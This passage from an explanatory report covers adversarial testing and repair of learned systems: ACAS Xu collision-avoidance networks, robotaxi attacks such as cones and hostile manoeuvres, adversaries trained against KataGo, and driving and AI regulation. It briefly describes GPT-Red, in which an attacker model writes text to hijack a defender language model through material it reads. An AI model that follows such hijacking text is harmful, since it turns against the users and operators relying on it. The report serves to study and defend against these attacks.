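However, the proofs cover only one piece of advice at a time. A network that advises a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead may still advise it too late, or reverse the advice a few seconds later. Bak and Tran tested the closed loop, in which the aircraft moves and the networks give new advice every second.

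The researchers worked backwards from near collisions, which they divided into about 1.27 million small groups by position, speed and heading. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and checked whether the networks would have given the advice that led from there to the collision. They repeated this step until either no possible earlier positions remained, which ruled out that group, or the two aircraft were so far apart that the system had not yet started giving advice, which meant that the system could fail. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, to keep the number of cases manageable, and afterwards replayed each failure without rounding.

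The tests usually found a real failure in less than a minute. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the networks' instructions and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, so the failures required no hostile action. In one case, the victim was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are far apart as inputs to the network.

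Random simulation could easily have missed most of these failures. It found about one in 88,000 flights when the two aircraft were at the same altitude, and one in about 21 million when their altitudes were converging, because the timing also had to be right. It found failures only when the victim was flying at about 450 feet per second or less, while Bak and Tran found one at 964.

There is a proof of safety for a narrower set of conditions. If the victim flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs never has a near collision under the proof's assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. It doesn't apply to the original system without rounding, or to an intruder that turns. An attacker flying the intruder would turn, so the proof doesn't cover that threat.

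A recent alternative is to store corrections for the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, compare every answer from a network with the original table and keep a small list of the situations it gets wrong, with the correct answers. In flight, the computer checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, they report that the best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and that the network and list together reproduced the whole table in far less memory.

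That removes errors the network introduces, but not errors in the table. It also guarantees the right answer only at the points in the table. In the horizontal system, both aircraft had fixed speeds, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger. The same approach wouldn't work for a camera, because no table has the correct answer for every possible picture.

Scale is the main obstacle to formal verification. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large problems. Researchers are extending the tools, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a version for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But a proof about a camera also needs a rule that a computer can check, and defining "a pedestrian" by pixel values is very hard.

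Of the systems in these aircraft studies, only TCAS, which Lee and colleagues used for comparison, was in service. The table covers the others.

| Work | What was tested | What the other aircraft could do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Development versions of ACAS X, before the final standard | Fly in statistically plausible ways, then obey its own system's vertical advice | Near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft searches |
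| Katz and colleagues | Neural networks proposed for ACAS Xu | Be anywhere in a chosen region at one moment | Most rules held, but one fault needed retraining |
| Bak and Tran | An early prototype of the neural version of ACAS Xu | Fly straight at constant speed | Near collisions, usually found within a minute |
| Christensen and colleagues | Open-source demonstrations inspired by early prototypes | Be at any point in the table | Full agreement with the table at those points |

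These results therefore don't show that aircraft now flying have the same faults. The choice of test matters a lot, because the neural version passed many checks of its individual answers, but a closed-loop search still found collisions within a minute.

### Human attackers and complete vehicles

A red team is a group of people who play the attacker. They can try attacks that aren't on the list of permitted inputs, as the San Francisco protesters did with their cones. They can also show whether a person can carry out an attack that a program has found, as Kellin Pelrine did in Go. But they try far fewer things than a program does, so they may miss an exploit that takes a million attempts to find.

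Before the final check, which is to try the most promising attacks on the complete vehicle, testers can run the model in a real car without letting it steer. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with an Audi Q8 at three junctions for *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*. Three models that predict the car's path all had average errors below 0.08 metres in ordinary use, which did not reveal how vulnerable they were. Under the strongest attack, their predictions often ended more than 5 metres further off, and nearly 8 metres in the worst cases.

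The attack didn't use a permitted input, though. It changed each of the 97 numbers that described the scene to the model by up to 0.05, which is only five centimetres for a distance in metres. But some of the numbers record whether another road user is present and should be exactly 0 or 1, so no driver or pedestrian could produce the altered values. The test also wasn't a closed loop, because the predictions didn't affect the car. It measured the models' sensitivity with real sensor data, which is useful for comparing them, but it didn't demonstrate an attack that someone could use on a street.

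On a closed course, the car controls itself and testers can use soft dummies in place of people and vehicles. This is the only one of these methods that includes the real sensors, brakes and tyres together, so it can show whether an error in one component becomes an error in the whole system. It is also slow, since testing twenty candidate attacks at five speeds, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs. At ten minutes a run, that is about 167 hours, or four working weeks, with one car. Even ten safe runs in a row wouldn't rule out an attack that works only occasionally.

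For this reason, it makes sense to search for attacks with programs first and then check the results on the track. Testers should also run track tests of some attacks that failed in simulation, because otherwise they will miss weaknesses that don't appear in the simulator.

### Whether developers run such tests

ACAS X is the clearest evidence that developers sometimes use adversarial search. Lee and colleagues tested it during development, and the FAA's development team used their reports to assess the remaining risk. But ACAS X was a public programme with a single standard and outside research organisations on its validation team. Carmakers compete with one another, so they have less reason to share prototypes or publish the failures they find.

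Celik and colleagues write that developers of driverless cars run many simulated tests, but that "to the best of our knowledge, they are not testing for malicious physical interactions". Their examples are cones on the bonnet and hostile manoeuvres by other drivers. They also warn that once someone has found a manoeuvre that makes a car crash, people all over the world could copy it.

The statement deserves some weight, because the team works closely with driving software and Celik helped to develop ACERO. But the report describes no interviews with companies and no review of their test plans, and a company that had found such a weakness would have good reason to keep quiet. Waymo and Cruise certainly knew about cones by the summer of 2023, so it would be surprising if neither had run tests with them since. The statement is therefore better evidence that developers don't publish adversarial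 tests than that they don't run them.

A company could report its adversarial testing in its safety case, the structured argument that its product is safe enough to release. A useful safety case would state which attackers the company considered, what they were allowed to do, how much computing power the search for exploits used, and which exploits still worked at the end. Outsiders could then judge the result without seeing the exploits. Total mileage and crash rates can't replace this information because they describe ordinary traffic.

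Celik and colleagues' work was also at an early stage. They ran their experiments in simulation and left closed-track trials, in which human drivers would imitate attackers, for future research.

### Which test suits which weakness

A developer with a limited budget could start with the weaknesses that would do the most harm and choose tests accordingly.

| Kind of weakness | Test most likely to find it |
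|---|---|
| A strange manoeuvre that makes a learned controller fail repeatedly | An adversary trained against the frozen system |
| An unlucky but plausible series of ordinary events | Adaptive stress testing |
| A new fault that the previous version didn't have | Stress testing of both versions side by side |
| A forced stop, or another breach of a clear rule | Falsification or fuzzing |
| Too many crashes in normal traffic | Accelerated statistical testing |
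| A wrong answer from a small network with few inputs | Formal verification of the network |
| Reasonable individual answers that together lead to a collision | Closed-loop verification |
| A sign or pattern that misleads the cameras | Computer-optimised patterns, then trials on a closed course |
| A simple trick that nobody put on the list | A human red team |

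## Whether weaknesses are repaired once found, and what the rules require

Finding an exploit makes a machine safer only if someone can remove it. The best-documented attempt to do so involved KataGo. Tseng and colleagues tested the developer's repairs and two defences of their own. Each defence stopped the original cyclic adversary almost completely, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

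### Three repairs to KataGo

KataGo's developer added hand-written positions to the program's training, based on the cyclic attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from such positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more kinds of loop. A year later, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But the researchers trained an adversary further against this version, and the adversary won 65% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits a move. The developer added positions from the new attack in February 2024. The researchers then beat the May version with a larger, oblong loop.

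They also found an exploit that doesn't involve loops, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture, but the rules forbid it because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

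For their own first defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, a far larger share than its developer had used. After training in each round, KataGo won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just faced. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which the researchers trained outside these rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

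The remaining defence was the program built on a vision transformer.

| Defended program | New adversary | Program's search, visits per move | Adversary's wins | Attacker's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
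| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the nine | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute shares include the training of any earlier adversary that the attacker built on, so they overstate the compute needed to get past a repair. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671 GPU-days to train, but 3,378 of those went into its predecessor. The additional 293 GPU-days were less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. The transformer's share is high mainly because that program trained for only 563 GPU-days.

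The repairs helped. An undefended KataGo loses about 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and none of the defended versions in the table did that badly at the same level of search. But the repairs also left the program from the nine rounds weaker than the undefended KataGo, to which it lost 66% of games with equal search.

The benefit also depends heavily on search, which takes time. On high-end consumer hardware, 4,096 visits would take roughly 1.5 seconds, and 512 about 0.2 seconds. Driving software doesn't necessarily search this way, but a car often has to react within a fraction of a second, so an exploit that works only when a system has little time to compute could still matter on the road.

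The new cyclic attacks look much the same as the old one to a person. An amateur can stop them nearly every time by capturing the small group inside the loop before the loop is in danger. KataGo had to learn each variation separately, and its developer could train it on thousands of examples of the exploit without teaching it the general idea.

Tseng and colleagues suggest several ways to improve defences. Defending against any one known attack took little compute, and finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. A faster way to generate varied attacks might therefore help defenders more than attackers, because a developer could train against all of them before release. The researchers also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an adversary is still learning to beat it.

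### Later repairs outside Go

The same cycle has occurred in image recognition. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, describes how researchers defended models against simple one-step attacks, others defeated those defences with multi-step attacks, and the next defence also failed. It concludes that an attacker needs only one undefended route.

A small experiment in quantum computing shows the cycle of attack, repair and new attack. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a decoder, a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. A trained adversary fooled the decoder 91.2% of the time. After the decoder was retrained, the same adversary succeeded 16.2% of the time, and the decoder's ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to 94.5%. Successful attacks on its main weak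 point dropped by 96%, but a new adversary then found a different weak point.

Results from language models are more hopeful. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together. The attacker wrote text meant to hijack the defender through material it read, and the defender learned to resist. The defender's resistance to attacks outside the training set rose fairly steadily. Attackers often settled on a narrow class of tricks, but training against several defenders at once made the attacks more varied, which supports the suggestion from Go that variety matters. However, a set of attacks fixed in advance is an easier test than a new adversary trained against the finished model, and the Go defences failed against new adversaries.

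Evidence from physical machines is scarcer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists many attempts to train robots and other agents against adversaries. Most of the researchers tested their methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

### What engineers can add to a car or device

Engineers can put safeguards between a driving model and the brakes, whereas a Go program's move is final. Hand-written rules work well if someone can describe the failure precisely, which was possible for the pass attack on KataGo but not for its misjudgment of groups of stones that form a loop.

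Limits on what the machine does are even more useful, because engineers can set them without knowing how an attack works. The three-hour cap in the GlucOS insulin system is one example. Similarly, an emergency brake with its own radar can stop a car for an obstacle that a printed pattern has hidden from the camera, so engineers don't have to train the camera model to recognise every possible pattern.

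Forced stops are harder to repair in this way, because the adversary often exploits the safeguard itself. The engineer has to add a way to resume safely, such as a slow-speed mode or a remote operator, and the adversary may be able to exploit that too.

Operators can watch attempted attacks as they happen, which KataGo's developer could not do. The Go adversary lost thousands of games in private before it found a weakness. Someone who experiments on robotaxis leaves recordings of the failed attempts, so the company might repair a weakness before the attacker has learned to exploit it reliably. Attackers who practise in a simulator or on their own car avoid leaving the company such recordings.

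### How quickly a repair arrives

Suppose an exploit costs S to find and earns its user g a day, and the developer removes it after T days. It is profitable only if

gT > S

With invented figures of $6,000 to find and $100 a day in gains, the exploit pays for itself after 60 days, so a repair within a month would make it a bad investment. But the second exploit may be much cheaper than the first. In Go, the adversary that beat the May 2024 version needed less than a tenth of the training that had gone into its predecessor. If S falls to $600, a new variant pays for itself in six days. (None of this deters a protester, who isn't trying to make money.)

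T includes the time to notice the exploit, find its cause, and design, test and install a repair. Remote updates have made installation fast for many cars, but they do little to speed up the other steps. After Tesla's Autopilot recall, crashes continued in cars that had received the remedy, and the regulator opened a query into whether it worked. Robotaxis still stopped for misplaced cones in 2026, three years after the San Francisco protests. Their operators can change the software whenever they like, but have difficulty deciding what the cars should do.

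Learned models can also make the cause of a failure harder to find. Japan raised this problem at a UN meeting in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Japan's paper concerns "end-to-end" driving systems, in which one model handles everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may have trouble reproducing these systems' failures or tracing their causes.

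Fast updates also carry a risk. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity authorities of EU countries, warns that a government could pressure a supplier into hiding malicious changes in normal remote updates. Regulators could check every update, but that would delay genuine repairs. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities examine how a company manages its AI, including how it tests and controls changes, rather than approve each new model.

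US medical device manufacturers can ask the FDA to authorise certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes and how the company will test them, so it can make them later without a new application. This suits routine retraining on new data but is less helpful against an unforeseen exploit, because the repair may fall outside the plan.

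Industrial plants are usually the slowest to make repairs, since equipment can stay in service for decades and operators may have to wait for a planned shutdown to change it. If the learned model only advises or optimises, operators can quickly switch it off and return to conventional control until it is repaired. A hospital can likewise stop using a triage tool, but a robotaxi company can't switch off its driving software without suspending its service.

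### What the new driving rules ask of companies

The most important new rules for driverless cars come from the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum approved them in June 2026. The rules come in two closely related texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can use as a basis for their own rules. The other is a UN Regulation, under which participating countries approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals.

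The UN Regulation was not yet in force in late 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. Officials already call it by its expected number, 185.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes a broad safety requirement from the draft global text: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision." The clause has no exception for collisions that somebody provokes. If another driver blocks a robotaxi's view and the robotaxi hits a wall, a regulator could reasonably argue that its driving behaviour caused the crash. However, Sidley notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

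The rules for automated driving will mostly require companies to show that they manage safety well. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests. This has advantages for finding exploits, since an attacker could study a fixed test and avoid whatever it covers. But it also depends heavily on the judgment of the company and the official who reviews the safety case. If neither thinks of hostile road users, there is no guarantee that anyone will look for the exploits they could use.

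The rules also need more detail. The United Kingdom has pointed out that the UN Regulation sets some requirements without specific provisions for assessing them. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists draft guidance on unreasonable disruption to traffic, which could apply to forced stops, but "unreasonable" does not specify how long a car may wait behind a cone.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on its legal database EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to provide documents showing that the driving system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" in the relevant scenarios. How well this covers deliberate attacks depends largely on who chooses the scenarios, because a manufacturer could leave out hostile behaviour and still provide excellent evidence about everything else.

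The United States has been less prescriptive. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited public comments on the global text. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. The guidance's proposed chapters include emergency responders, roadworks, remote assistance and safety cases. No chapter is specifically about people who try to exploit the car, although the one on testing could cover them.

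Japan's proposal that driverless cars carry marker lamps showing when the system is driving might make forced stops easier. Japan cites surveys in which about 70% of respondents supported making this visible from outside. The lamps would help the police and might reassure other road users, but impatient drivers could also use them to identify cars that are certain to yield, which Volvo tried to prevent by leaving its test cars unmarked.

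### Between safety and security

Safety engineers traditionally study accidents, while security engineers study intruders. Deliberately causing a car to crash by driving near it is neither an accident nor an intrusion, so both safety and security rules could miss it. The wording of the main rules partly supports this idea.

The central safety standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera model has trouble with an unusual scene. It also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but excludes "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

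UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity. Its text on EUR-Lex defines cybersecurity as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". ISO/SAE 21434, the corresponding engineering standard, also concerns a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems.

The table shows how the wording of ISO 21448 and Regulation 155 could plausibly apply to four exploits. A regulator might interpret it differently.

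| Exploit | ISO 21448 | UN Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful manoeuvre makes the car crash | Covers the weakness, since the other driver isn't misusing the car's features | Hard to call a cyber threat |
| A printed pattern hides a stop sign | Covers the camera's weakness, unless the pattern counts as a cybersecurity threat | Possibly, since a camera is an electronic component |
| Someone puts a cone on the bonnet | Unclear, because this could count as feature abuse | Hard to call a cyber threat |
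| A driver fools the attention monitor | Covers foreseeable misuse, but perhaps not deliberate cheating | Unlikely if the driver only imitates attention |

The strongest reason to doubt the gap is that the safety standard covers the weakness itself. A car that fails to detect a bend when another vehicle blocks its view has a performance insufficiency, whether or not the other driver meant to block it. An engineer who finds the weakness can't dismiss it just because an attacker might use it.

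The engineer might still decide that the situation is too rare to matter. ISO 21448 aims for "the absence of unreasonable risk", and risk normally depends on how often a situation arises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company accepts any hazard that causes fewer than one crash per billion miles. A car that always crashes in a situation that occurs once every 10 billion miles meets that standard. If someone stages the situation twice a week for cars in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, the hazard causes a crash every 2 million miles, which is 500 times the accepted rate.

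Security engineers use a more suitable method here, because they estimate how feasible an attack is, regardless of how often it would happen by chance. But they usually start from the vehicle's computers and connections, so they may never consider a cone or a feigned lane change. The gap is therefore partly due to method, since a safety team may find the exploit but underestimate it, and the security team that would have taken it seriously may not look for it.

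Reporting could have the same problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to widen the cybersecurity incidents that companies must report, from a compromised control unit to "any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (an ECU is one of the small computers in a car). This would include attacks that did not succeed, but it would still be hard to apply to someone who traps a car with a traffic cone. Safety monitoring covers crashes and near misses, so it would probably record a dangerous manoeuvre, but an incident that only traps the car may not count as either.

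Officials have worked on other gaps. The NIS Cooperation Group concluded that vehicle approval rules, written mainly for traffic safety, don't sufficiently protect against malicious suppliers. In April 2026, a UN task force on vehicle cybersecurity discussed amendments to Regulation 155, including one on the remote operation of driverless cars (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Both concerns involve access to the car's systems.

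Two newer documents could help connect the fields. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, treats inadequate outputs from an AI component as a safety problem. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case that covers the whole system and its surroundings. A company could use either to argue that it has considered hostile road users. However, both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so a company can otherwise skip the subject.

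### Laws that name adversarial inputs

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to closing the gap. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting their vulnerabilities, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. The wording covers attacks that don't involve breaking into the system, so it clearly includes printed patterns and plausibly includes carefully chosen manoeuvres.

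But the duty has not yet taken effect. EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act's list includes safety components in road-traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity, so the earlier date will apply to infrastructure operators.

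The EU AI Act mostly does not apply directly to cars. The EU's vehicle laws cover them instead, and the Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 of the Act into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A robotaxi company therefore has no direct duty under Article 15 to defend its cars against adversarial examples, although the supplier of a machine-learning traffic-signal controller may have one.

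American medical rules take a similar approach through guidance. The FDA expects manufacturers of connected devices to assess cybersecurity threats before they apply for authorisation. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also lists model evasion as a threat, in which someone crafts an input to make a model give the wrong answer. A clinic that alters a scan before submitting it would be an example. Guidance doesn't bind manufacturers the way a law does, and an insurer's billing model may not count as a medical device at all.
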